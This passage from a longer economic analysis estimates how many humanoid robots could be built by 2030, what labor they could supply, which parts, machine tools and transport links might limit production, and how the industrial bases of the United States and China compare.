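It then lowers the estimate because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and suppliers would need time to make enough precision gearboxes. For late 2030, it considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only with unusual luck. Losing a year of growth would cause a reduction of about this size, since production growing by a factor of 3.5 or 5.5 a year for only two years would reach 2.5 to 6 million a year.

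Epoch AI assumes throughout that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It leaves out robots that build other robots and very capable AI directing the work, so its forecast is somewhat low for estimating what AI workers can add. AI workers could help design production lines, find faults and qualify new suppliers. If they multiplied the output of robot factories by 1.2 to 1.5, as better management might elsewhere, production would rise from 3 million robots a year to between 3.6 and 4.5 million. They couldn't remove most of the delay before the factories open.

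The other important assumption is that robots will be able to do most manual tasks by the end of 2027, which Epoch AI doesn't predict. If that takes until 2029, the market forecasts are a better guide to 2030. An average of 600,000 and 3 million describes neither case, so an analyst should report both and say how likely each one is.

### Converting robots into workers

To convert robots into workers, multiply the number in service by four factors:

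Worker-equivalents = robots × relative hours × relative speed × reliability × share of tasks

Relative hours are the hours a robot is available in a year divided by a full-time worker's annual hours, taken here as 2,000. Relative speed is how fast the robot works compared with a person. Reliability is the share of its work that nobody has to redo. The share of tasks is the fraction of its available time when the workplace has work it can do.

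Suppose a warehouse robot is available for 6,000 hours a year, with the rest going to charging, repairs and closures. Its relative hours are then 3, meaning it is available for three times as many hours as a person works. It works at half a person's speed, which lowers the figure to 1.5. Four-fifths of its work is good enough, which lowers it to 1.2. It can move boxes but can't deal with torn packaging or climb into a truck, so it has suitable work only 40% of the time. The final figure is 0.48, so the robot does the work of about half a person.

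No published survey gives these factors for working humanoids, so the values below are invented. They show how much the result depends on performance.

| | Trial robot | Useful robot | Very capable robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available hours a year | 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Relative hours | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Relative speed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Share of tasks | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
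| Workers per robot | 0.04 | 0.48 | 2.7 |

With the trial values, the 4,000 or so humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 would do the work of about 170 people. They might not save any labor, because if one technician looks after 20 robots, each robot uses 0.05 of a worker, slightly more than a trial robot supplies. After the same deduction, the useful robot would still supply 0.43 of a worker.

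Estimates can easily count a weakness twice. For example, if the available hours already exclude repairs, reliability shouldn't include breakdowns again. The share of tasks also depends on how a firm organizes its work. A large warehouse could combine the box-moving from 20 jobs and keep a few robots busy with it, raising their share close to 1. Once robots do all the box-moving, adding more won't help unless they can learn other tasks.

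The formula uses the stock of robots, so an analyst first has to convert Epoch AI's annual production rates into a stock. If production grows smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030, factories will have built about 3 million robots over that period. If it reaches 10 million a year instead, they will have built about 7.5 million. The stock would be smaller in either case if most of the growth came late or if robots wore out quickly. Output over 2030 would also be lower than the year-end stock suggests, because fewer robots would be in service earlier in the year. In the first case, the average for the year would be only about 2 million.

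| Humanoids in service at the end of 2030 | Useful robots | Very capable robots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1.4 million workers | 8 million workers |
| 7.5 million | 3.6 million workers | 20 million workers |

Epoch AI notes that billions of people do physical work. If the number is 2 billion, even the largest figure in the table is 1% of it. In the ceiling calculation, physical labor and physical capital receive about equal shares of income, so 1% more physical labor raises P, and with it the output ceiling, by about half a percent. The effect would be much larger in a country that kept most of the robots, or in an industry that suited them well, such as warehousing. An analyst who counts the robots as workers must not also count them as capital.

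Epoch AI's range of 1.5 million to 10 million robots a year spans a factor of about seven, while the trial robot and the very capable one differ by a factor of more than 60. A better count of shipments would therefore improve the estimate less than a few months of reliable records of how many hours humanoids worked on real production lines and how often a person had to step in.

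## Checking parts, machine tools and transport for shortages

Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million to 10 million humanoids a year by late 2030 assumes that suppliers can make enough parts. To check this, an analyst lists the parts in one robot and divides the world's yearly output of each part by the number one robot needs. The smallest result is the most robots anyone could build in a year with today's supply. For humanoids, it is about 500,000, limited by the supply of precision gearboxes.

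### The parts of a humanoid

A reducer is a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Epoch AI assumes that a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, mostly for joints that carry weight, and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 robots. It also makes about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, which fit into tight spaces such as wrists. Epoch AI estimates that these are enough for at most 1 million robots, which implies 12 per robot.

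| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year from today's supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducer | Drives thighs and other load-bearing joints | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducer | Drives elbows and similar joints | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducer | Drives wrists and other compact joints | 1 million |
| Torque sensor | Measures the twisting force at a joint | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoder | Measures a joint's angle | 1.25 million |
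| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a strong straight push | 1.5 million |
| Ball screw or lead screw | Does the same for lighter loads | 2.5 million |
| Motion controller | Coordinates the motors | 3.75 million |
| Servo motor | Supplies the movement | 4.5 million |

Many other parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Epoch AI warns that public data on motors, screws and sensors are limited, so the true ceilings for those parts are probably higher than the table shows.

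A ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the number built in 2025, but only about eight times the annual rate at which makers shipped them in the third quarter of 2026. Production would reach it after three more doublings, or in two to two and a half years if each doubling took eight to ten months. So reducers aren't limiting production yet, but they could by about 2029 if their supply doesn't grow.

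### How a reducer works

In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear. Several gears around it roll along the inside of a toothed ring and carry the output shaft with them. If the central gear has 20 teeth and the ring has 80, the motor turns five times for each turn of the output, and the output has five times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction.

A strain wave reducer gets a much larger reduction in one step. Its main part is a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside, which sits inside a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug that presses the cup against the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, so the reduction is 100 to 1. A motor running at 3,000 turns a minute would turn the joint 30 times a minute.

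Small gaps between gear teeth cause large errors at the end of a limb. If the teeth in a shoulder joint sit 30 mm from its center and have 20 micrometers of play, about a quarter of the width of a hair, a hand 600 mm away can wobble by 0.4 mm. Play in the elbow and wrist adds to that. The cup in a strain wave reducer also bends twice for every turn of the motor, or 360,000 times an hour at 3,000 turns a minute, so a small flaw in the steel can grow into a crack.

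Manufacturers therefore need accurate machines, instruments to check the results, and time to test how long the gearboxes last. A 6,000-hour wear test takes more than eight months at one setting, even if AI workers analyze the data instantly. Testing many units at once, or under heavier loads, can shorten the wait.

### How fast the supply could grow

Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans, which would support 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year. It considers an increase of 10 to 30 times plausible after a surge in demand, enough for 5 million to 15 million a year.

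The larger figures look less extreme as yearly rates. If reducer output had doubled by the end of 2027 and a surge began then, output would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 a year to reach ten times today's level by the end of 2030, and by a factor of 2.5 a year to reach 30 times. American production of fighter planes and tanks grew faster than that in the Second World War.

Epoch AI is fairly optimistic because reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometers, not the nanometers of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers also accept low margins and work close to their customers, so they can revise designs quickly. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* is more cautious and classes strain wave reducers as hard to scale because they need dedicated tooling, measuring equipment and long approval tests by customers. Suppliers are also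 reluctant to build production lines without a promise of steady orders, which robot makers can't yet give. A surge in demand would remove this last obstacle but not the others.

McKinsey sees an even greater risk of shortage in planetary roller screws, although Epoch AI's table puts them well above the limit. Both can be right, because the table measures today's supply, while McKinsey judges how easily suppliers could increase it. Roller screws come from a few specialized makers, take a long time to deliver and have few substitutes.

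An analyst should therefore give each part its own growth rate. Suppose output of planetary and cycloidal reducers rises tenfold, strain wave reducers fivefold and roller screws only threefold. The ceiling would then be 5 million robots for both groups of reducers and 4.5 million for roller screws, so roller screws would now be scarcer than any reducer. Torque sensors could be scarcer still, because McKinsey says that makers have automated little of the production process and must calibrate each sensor carefully. If sensor output also tripled, the ceiling would be 3.75 million robots.

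### How the design changes the answer

The number of robots the world can build depends on how many parts each one needs, as well as on the supply of parts. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey. An actuator is the motor, gearbox and electronics that move one joint. Epoch AI's simpler robot has 22 reducers, so adding 50 for the fingers would more than triple the number. If all 50 were strain wave reducers from the existing supply, each robot would need 62 strain wave reducers and the world could build only about 190,000 robots a year.

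Even that figure may be too high. Finger reducers are much smaller than those for shoulders and knees, and factories that make the larger ones may not be able to make the small ones. Finger reducers belong on a separate line of the parts list, with their own supply figure.

Estimates for ordinary humanoids also vary. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) says that a humanoid uses 20 to 40 strain wave reducers and a similar number of planetary ones, but elsewhere it cites teardowns that found 14 or 15 strain wave reducers and about as many planetary ones. With 15 planetary reducers per robot, today's supply is enough for 200,000 robots instead of 500,000. An analyst should use the parts list of a specific model where one exists.

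Simpler designs can raise the ceiling. Epoch AI notes that warehouse work and light manufacturing often don't need full hands, and that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. Replacing legs with a wheeled base removes several joints. But if that change cut the planetary reducers per robot from six to two and left the four cycloidal ones, the ceiling would still be 500,000, because the supply of cycloidal reducers sets that limit.

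Substituting one type of reducer for another could raise output to at most about 770,000 robots a year, unless robots had fewer joints or more factories were built. Factories make 5 million planetary and cycloidal reducers a year in total, and each robot needs ten of them, so swapping only these two types would still limit output to 500,000 robots. If engineers could use any of the three types in any joint, the combined 17 million reducers would be enough for the 770,000 robots, at 22 reducers each.

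AI workers could help redesign a joint around an available part, because this is mostly cognitive work. They could compare thousands of arrangements and simulate the loads on each. Engineers would still have to build and test the best ones.

### Other buyers and announced factories

Epoch AI's ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the whole world supply of each part. Ignoring other buyers is a common error. Factory arms, for example, also use reducers. A six-jointed arm usually needs one at each joint, so the roughly 570,000 arms built in 2025 may have used up to 3.4 million reducers.

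Demand from those buyers is rising too. In the third quarter of 2026, orders for Japanese industrial robots rose 36.1% from a year earlier but production rose only 8.2%, according to JARA's *マニピュレータ、ロボット統計 受注・生産・出荷（用途別）実績【会員ベース】*. Japanese makers took orders for about 67,000 robots and built about 51,000.

Four-legged robots also use planetary reducers, and Epoch AI's figures imply that each needs four. In its scenario, the world builds 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year by the end of 2027. Together they would need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the world makes now. If reducer output doubles on schedule, they would use about half of it.

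Humanoid makers might outbid the other buyers if their robots were valuable enough, so subtracting all existing uses would be too strict, and it makes sense to report a range. If other buyers kept half of each type, for example, the ceiling would be between 250,000 and 500,000. Any robots that other buyers couldn't build as a result would be a loss of physical capital, which an estimate of national output has to subtract.

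Another error is to count announced capacity as current supply, whether of parts or finished robots. The Chinese company Leaderdrive is investing in capacity for another million strain wave reducers a year, according to Interesting Engineering. At 12 per robot, that would supply about 83,000 more humanoids a year, but only once the lines run at full speed and customers have approved the product. An analyst can list such projects with their expected start dates and count only what they are likely to deliver each year.

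### The machines that make the parts

To make more reducers, a supplier needs more machine tools, which are powered machines that cut or form metal. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutter, a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the metal, and a press bends or stamps it. For a typical steel gear, a lathe shapes the blank, a gear-cutting machine cuts the teeth, and a furnace hardens the steel. Heating distorts the teeth slightly, so a grinding machine removes the last few hundredths of a millimeter.

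Machine tools contain many precise metal parts, including spindles, screws and the guides along which the cutter slides, and other machine tools make those parts. 宇都宮 (2026), in *〈工作機械受注〉夏枯れかき消し絶好調継続､8月は前年比164.7％で過去2位の1978億円､外需は過去最高を更新*, repeats the industry's description of its products as "machines that make machines". An expansion starts slowly because some of the first new machine tools have to go to the factories that make them.

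The world produced €76.1 billion worth of machine tools in 2025, according to *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), the yearly report of VDW, the German machine tool builders' association. Cutting machines accounted for €51.7 billion and forming machines for €24 billion. The total fell 2.8% in euros but rose about 1% in dollars, so output was roughly flat.

By a rough calculation, that industry could equip a tenfold rise in reducer output with around 13% of the cutting machines the world makes in a year. The calculation assumes that each reducer takes one hour of machine time, an invented figure, and that each machine runs 6,000 hours a year. Raising output from 17 million reducers to 170 million would then take 25,500 more machines. American Machinist's *Machine Tool Demand Up +30% YTD* reports that American firms ordered 1,922 machines for $583.4 million in May 2026, or about $304,000 each. At that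 price, the extra machines would cost about $7.8 billion. If each reducer took three hours, the share of the world's yearly production would be about 40%.

Spread over several years, either amount looks manageable for the industry as a whole. But many of the machines would have to be gear cutters and precision grinders, which are only part of the total and probably cost more than average. In 2025 their German makers had room to produce more. Output of grinding machines fell 17% and that of gear-cutting machines 14%, and German machine tool plants overall ran at 75.6% of capacity. VDW variously gives the long-term average as 86% and 88%. Returning to that level would raise the plants' output by about 15%.

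The machine tool industry's recovery after 2009 shows how fast output can grow when plants have idle capacity, but it is a poor guide to how quickly builders could expand beyond that capacity. World output rose 67% between 2009 and 2011, by VDW's figures, but 2009 was a deep slump, and output in 2011 was only 20% above its 2008 level.

Machine tools can also run short of parts. Chinese builders mostly buy their electronic controls from the Japanese companies Fanuc and Mitsubishi, and those controls have been scarce since April 2026, according to a broker's report cited in 中财网's *人工智能、新能源等下游需求改善 国产工业母机订单排到明年* (2026). A builder can't ship a machine without its controls, even if the frame is finished. Humanoid robots and machine tools both use ball screws and linear guides, so a rush to build robots could delay the machine tools needed to make more robot parts.

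### Delivery times in 2025 and 2026

Machine tools went from plentiful to scarce within about a year. In 2025, VDW said the Chinese market had too much capacity and short delivery times. In February 2026, Japan's machine tool builders expected orders of 1.7 trillion yen for the year, up 7.6%, according to SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan’s machine tool order outlook 2026* (2026).

Japanese machine tool orders reached 223.2 billion yen in September, up 60% from a year earlier and the highest monthly total since records began in 1988. 徳田 (2026), in *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念*, reports that the yearly total was close to 2 trillion yen. Growth slowed to 42.5% in October, according to dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026).

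American orders rose even faster. They passed $1 billion in September, 101.7% more than a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* (2026). The September figure is probably higher than the trend, because many firms order at the industry's main American trade show, which takes place every second September. Orders for the year to date rose 45%.

Deliveries can lag well behind orders. German orders rose 15% at the beginning of 2026, but production in the first quarter was about 10% lower than a year earlier. Quality Magazine's *US Machinery Orders Outstripping Shipments. What Happens Next?* (2026) reports longer waits and growing backlogs for American machinery of all kinds.

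Japan has the same problem. Yoshii (2026) calculates in *Machinery Order Backlogs Reach a Record High* that ten categories of machine and customer account for about 60% of the increase in Japan's machinery backlog since January 2023. When orders are this concentrated, a few makers reach full capacity while others could still produce more. The Japanese version, *過去最大となった機械受注残高、その背景と影響は？* (吉井, 2026), adds that labor shortages help explain the capacity limits and that the average time from order to sale has risen.

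Average delivery times for machine tools are harder to find than order figures. A Chinese maker of circuit-board drilling machines told state television in October 2026 that it had orders until the second quarter of 2027, 中财网 reports. That implies a wait of roughly five to eight months, though demand for this type of machine is unusually high. An analyst who needs a delivery time for gear grinders can ask their makers, or divide a maker's backlog by its monthly shipments. For example, a maker with €90 million of unfilled orders that ships €10 million a month has a nine-month queue.

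By the same arithmetic, if orders run 45% above shipments for a year, the queue grows by 5.4 months of output.

The queue for machine tools can also shrink again, so today's shortage may not be permanent. By VDW's figures, German machine tool makers took in about €5.5 billion more in orders than they produced from 2021 to 2023, adding nearly five months' work to the queue. In 2024 and 2025 they produced €3.1 billion more than they took in, removing about three months' work. These estimates are rough because customers cancel some orders. Capacity utilization fell from 89.6% in 2023 to 75.6% in 2025. The present boom depends partly on AI spending, and 徳田 notes concern in Japan that firms are investing too much in AI. If that spending fell, reducer makers might get their machines sooner.

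### Moving the goods

Vehicles, cranes and loading docks limit how much freight moves, however well AI workers plan. The analyst can find the step with the least capacity in the same way as for parts. Suppose a port's cranes can unload 6,000 containers a day, trucks can take away 4,000, and warehouses can empty 3,500. The contents of only 3,500 containers reach customers each day, and faster cranes would fill the port's yard sooner without increasing deliveries.

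Warehouses have the most automation. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of its robots are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves or carts across a flat floor, which doesn't require legs or hands. Factories and warehouses are also buying more robot arms to move goods. JARA counted about 12,100 Japanese robots shipped for material handling in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier.

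Humanoid robots contribute very little so far. Interesting Engineering reports that Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO by late 2025, under a contract signed in 2024. Even if that took only 250 working days, Digit moved about 400 totes a day, which one person could do by moving a little under one a minute. Agility's fleet had logged more than 65,000 hours across all its customers. If the robots matched human speed, that would equal about 33 people working full-time for a year.

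A humanoid made by Figure AI did a similar job inside BMW's factory in South Carolina. It moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, which is a respectable pace for a narrow task. At ten hours a shift, though, it worked only 125 shifts in 11 months, so it was idle for much of that time.

Driverless trucks could carry more freight without adding trucks. American rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour break, so a truck with one driver is idle for much of the day. A driverless truck that ran for 20 hours a day could cover about 1.8 times the distance. That would raise physical input, P, in the ceiling formula, but only on routes where the trucks can operate and depots can load them at night.

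Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in May 2025, starting with a single truck. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer, at the truck maker's request. The United States has about 2 million drivers of heavy trucks, so even a thousand driverless trucks, each doing the work of two drivers, would add about 0.1% to trucking capacity. Better use of ordinary trucks is likely to add more capacity than driverless trucks over the next year or two.

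Ports are unlikely to limit deliveries of robots. Shanghai, the world's busiest container port, handled about 51.5 million 20-foot containers in 2024, or roughly 141,000 a day. If 20 crated humanoids fit in each container, 5 million robots would fill 250,000 containers, less than two days of Shanghai's traffic. The steel, ore and fuel for a larger industrial economy would take up far more space, and much of that cargo travels in bulk ships that need different berths and cranes. An analyst should check transport against the tonnage of materials, using separate figures for containers and bulk cargo.

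## Comparing the industrial bases of the United States and China

The earlier estimates of parts and machine tools cover the whole world, but a country can use only what it has at home or can buy abroad. The comparison between the United States and China depends on the measure, so an analyst has to pick one that fits the question. China has several times as much industry as the United States by most physical measures, but its manufacturing generates only about 1.6 times as much income. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China.

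### Robots in use and robots added

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 9.2 times as many as the almost 38,500 installed in American factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The gap in robots already at work is smaller. The United States had 393,700 in 2024 (IFR, *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio*, 2025), and China had 2,027,190 (Müller, *World Robotics 2025*, 2025), or 5.1 times as many.

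The ratio of China's robot stock to America's is rising because most new American robots replace old ones. The federation computes the stock from past installations, assuming that a robot lasts about 12 years. American factories installed only 30% more robots in 2024 than ten years earlier, so many of the robots they buy replace retired ones. China has been the largest market since 2013, according to Müller, but its purchases have grown much faster than America's, so it still retires few robots compared with the number it buys. In 2024 the American stock grew by roughly 11,500 although factories installed about 34,200, so two-thirds of the new robots were replacements. China's stock grew by about 267,000, more than 20 times as much, on 295,000 installations, so fewer than a tenth of its new robots were replacements.

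If each country retired the same share of its robots in 2025 as in 2024, China ended the year with about 2.35 million robots, 5.7 times as many as the United States, which had about 409,000. China's retirements will rise sharply around 2030, when the robots it bought in the late 2010s reach the end of their assumed lives.

The gap also varies by industry. The Chinese figures below come from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and the American ones from IFR's June 2026 release.

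| Industry | China, 2025 | United States, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 78,900 | 13,500 | 5.8 |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | about 3,000 | about 26 |
| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | about 3,000 | about 32 |
| All industries | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | 9.2 |

The metal and machinery row matters most for estimating how fast a country could build more factories, because that industry makes machine tools and many of their parts. One year's figures for a single industry can mislead, so averages over three or four years are safer. For example, Popa (2026) reports in *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%* that Chinese food and drink makers installed 37% fewer robots in 2025 after installing 86% more in 2024.

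### Who supplies the robots

Chinese companies made 195,000 of the robots that China installed in 2025, or 55%. Their share rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). It slipped in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales grew 27% and Chinese suppliers' sales grew only 15%. Chinese companies have 85% of the domestic market for robots used in metal and machinery.

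If every foreign supplier left, China could still install about five times as many robots a year as the United States does, provided its own makers could get parts. The 55% figure counts robots by brand, so it is only a rough guide to where they come from. Some foreign brands, such as ABB, build robots in China, and some Chinese robots contain Japanese parts. The United States buys most of its robot arms from Japanese and European companies, so its supply depends on good relations with Japan and Europe.

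China's government wants more of this production at home. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, puts robotics at the center of industrial policy and directs AI research toward physical uses. Thousands of regional and industry plans have to follow it. According to Xinhua, the robotics strategy stresses technological self-reliance and the modernization of older industries. The plan forecasts that humanoid robots will reach the market in quantity only toward 2030. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) doesn't expect mass adoption of humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term, though it does expect AI to spread widely among conventional robots within five to ten years. IFR's members include makers of conventional robots, so it has some interest in that view.

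The United States has no equivalent plan. A3, the North American automation trade association, has proposed one to lawmakers, with a federal robotics office, tax incentives and a requirement that the government buy American robots.

Planned factories add no capacity until they are built, so they belong in the growth rate rather than the starting figures. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) forecasts that China's robot market will grow 5% to 10% a year through 2029. China would then install between 430,000 and 520,000 robots in 2029, or 53% to 64% of the world total the IFR expects.

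### Why the United States leads in robots per worker

Robot density is the number of industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. It was 307 in the United States and 166 in China in IFR's June 2026 figures, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan.

Until recently the federation ranked China far higher. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* put it third in the world and the United States tenth. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gave China's density as 567. The Substack post *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by ameliakmichael, found the likely reason. Dividing China's robot count by its published density for 2023 gives a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million, close to a Chinese yearbook's figure for "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that excludes private companies.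 China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed.

In April 2026 IFR switched to updated Chinese labor data and lowered the figure to 166 robots per 10,000 workers. The post's estimate of 167 was close partly by coincidence, because it divided the 2023 stock of robots by 105 million workers. IFR used the larger 2024 stock, which implies a workforce of about 122 million, close to the census total including the self-employed. Excluding the self-employed would give a 2024 density of about 193, still well below the American figure.

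Changes in the count of workers can distort robot density in other countries too. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) lowered South Korea's density from 1,220 to 1,066 in November. Korean factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025, so the drop probably reflects a change in the count of workers rather than the loss of an eighth of their robots. According to Our World in Data (2024), the labor statistics behind the measure combine data from international bodies such as the OECD with national figures for six countries, including China and the United States. The latest ranking still places the United States below Sweden, which is fifth, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

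Robot density is the number of robots per manufacturing worker, so even with a perfect count of workers it is the wrong measure of national capacity. If China closed a thousand workshops that had no robots, its density would rise while its output fell. Singapore ranks second in the world in density with a small number of robots, because it has few manufacturing workers.

Robot density is useful for judging how much manual work remains for robots to take over, or how exposed factories are to a shortage of workers. China would need about 3.75 million robots to match the American density of 307. At 2025's pace of net additions, it would reach that number in a little over four years, if its workforce stayed the same size. Jeff Burnstein, the president of A3, told The Robot Report that China is likely to rise quickly in the ranking if it keeps adopting robots at its present rate.

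### The value of what factories add

Manufacturing value added is the usual measure of a country's industrial size. The World Bank defines it as an industry's output minus the goods and services used up in production, without deducting for wear on machines (Our World in Data, 2026). Aris (2026), in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*, cites World Bank figures that put China's share of the global total at about 28%, the United States' at 17%, the eurozone's at 15% and Japan's at 5%. In 2004 the American share was 22%, and China's was less than a third of its current level.

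These shares reflect market prices and exchange rates as well as quantities of goods. Voronoi's charts of United Nations data put China's manufacturing value added at more than $5 trillion in 2022, or 31% of the world total, and at $4.8 trillion in 2023, or 29% (*China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower*). Official Chinese figures show manufacturing output up about 5% in 2023, but factory-gate prices fell 3% and the yuan lost about 4.5% against the dollar. Together, these changes turn a 5% rise in quantity into a fall of almost 3% in dollars. In the World Bank series that Opportimes (2025) reproduces, China's share similarly fell from 30% in 2022 to 27% in 2024.

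Comparing physical quantities therefore requires correcting for prices. If the same goods cost 30% less in China on average, an invented but plausible figure, the ratio of Chinese to US value added rises from 1.6 to about 2.4. Price indexes for GDP as a whole would overcorrect, because they include haircuts and rents, whose prices differ between countries much more than those of pumps.

China's manufacturing sector is larger relative to that of the United States when measured by gross output than by value added. Suppose a plant buys $900 of parts, assembles a robot and sells it for $1,000. Its gross output is $1,000 and its value added is $100. If the robot's motor came from another domestic plant, gross output counts the motor twice, once when the motor maker sells it and again in the robot's price. China's long domestic supply chains raise its gross output in this way. The economist Richard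 Baldwin calculated that in 2020 China had 35% of the world's gross manufacturing output, 2.9 times the US share of about 12%, and 29% of its value added, 1.8 times the US share of about 16%.

Value added is the right measure for national income because it doesn't count anything twice. Gross output better shows how much material passes through a country's factories, and so how much production there is for AI workers to schedule. A comparison of the two countries should use the same measure for both.

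Studies of advanced industries sometimes also report specialization, which measures how much of an economy those industries make up. *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, found that China leads the United States in these industries taken together. ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026) adds that American output in these industries would have had to be 56% higher in 2022 to match China's specialization. A small country could be more specialized than either and still produce very little.

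### Machine tools, steel, ships and electricity

Comparing physical quantities avoids the problem of prices, but each quantity covers only one kind of production. The figures here are rounded and come from slightly different years.

China makes roughly a third of the world's machine tools by value, and the United States makes a little under a tenth. The gap in purchases is smaller because the United States imports many of the machine tools it uses. Production indicates how well a country could equip new factories if trade stopped, and purchases indicate how fast it is equipping them now. Both are measured by value, so they understate China's share of the number of machines, because many Chinese machines are cheap. They may also overstate China's ability to make the most precise machines. Many Chinese machine tools run on Japanese electronic controls, as the shortage of those controls in 2026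 showed.

China made about 960 million tonnes of steel in 2025, roughly 12 times the United States' 82 million, according to the World Steel Association. But a large part of China's steel goes into buildings, and robots need very little. A humanoid weighs perhaps 60 kilograms, so even 10 million of them would take less than 1% of a year's American steel output. Steel output matters more for how many factories, bridges and ships a country could build at once.

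Chinese yards build slightly more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, and American yards build about 0.1%. This ratio of several hundred to one applies to shipbuilding and not to industry in general. But it does mean that American AI workers would have few commercial shipyards at home to improve, however good their designs.

Of these measures, electricity generation shows the smallest gap. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 2.3 times the United States' 4,400. Industry uses a much larger share of electricity in China than in the United States. Data centers also need electricity, so what a country uses to run AI workers isn't available to its factories.

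### People who can do the work

Robot densities from the International Federation of Robotics imply that China has about 122 million manufacturing workers and the United States about 12.8 million, a ratio of 9.5. Nearly all of them do work that a computer can't do alone, so AI workers would advise them.

Headcounts don't measure skill or equipment. Value added per worker in 2023 was about $39,000 in China and $220,000 in the United States. This gap overstates the difference in skill, because American workers have more machinery per person, make more expensive products and sell at higher prices, and because the Chinese headcount includes 18 million self-employed people, many of whom presumably work in small shops.

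Ideally, an analyst would compare the number of toolmakers, machinists, welders and maintenance technicians in each country, but definitions of these jobs differ too much for a simple comparison. A practical alternative is to list the occupations a particular expansion needs and look up each one in national data. If a plan to make reducers needs 5,000 people who can set up gear grinders, a surplus of phone assemblers won't meet that need. AI workers could speed up training by guiding beginners through each step, which would help most where there are many beginners and machines for them to practice on.

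### Whether spare capacity counts

China's capacity utilization is 73.5%, close to the American 75.8%, although critics often say China has too many factories. If both countries reached 80%, China would add output equal to about 2.5% of world manufacturing and the United States about 0.9%, partly because China's industry is larger. These estimates are rough because the two governments define capacity differently and the Chinese figure also covers mines and utilities.

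Overcapacity means low prices and losses for investors, but it also gives a country that suddenly needs more goods plants that can start without waiting for construction. Whether it helps depends on what the idle plants make. A car factory with spare presses and motor lines could switch to making robots fairly quickly, but a cement kiln could not. Much of China's capacity also relies on foreign buyers, so if other countries put up tariffs, some plants could close before anyone found another use for them.

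Overcapacity also distorts value added. When too many factories compete, prices fall, and the same quantity of goods adds less value in dollars. China can therefore look weaker by this measure in the industries where it has the most capacity.

### Parts for humanoids and rare-earth magnets

Chinese companies already ship nearly all of the world's humanoid robots, and makers elsewhere buy many parts from China. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* estimates where the capacity to make several of these parts is located. A dash means McKinsey doesn't list the country separately for that part.

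| Part | China | Japan | Germany | South Korea | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets for motors | 90% | 3% | – | – | 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | 20% | – | – | 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | 30% | 15% | – | – | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | 20% | – | 15% | – | 35% |

China's position owes a lot to its electric vehicle industry, which makes more than two-thirds of the world's electric vehicles. Electric cars and humanoid robots both need batteries, compact electric motors and circuits that control the current to the motors. A supplier that makes motors for a million cars already has the winding machines, magnet contracts and engineers to make smaller motors for robots, so it can expand sooner than a company starting from nothing. But carmakers also compete with robot makers for the same parts.

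Most of the capacity to make bearings, sensors and circuit boards is outside China. If China stopped exporting encoders, for example, factories elsewhere could still make 60% of today's supply, enough for about 750,000 humanoids a year instead of 1.25 million. The shortfall would cause delays and raise prices.

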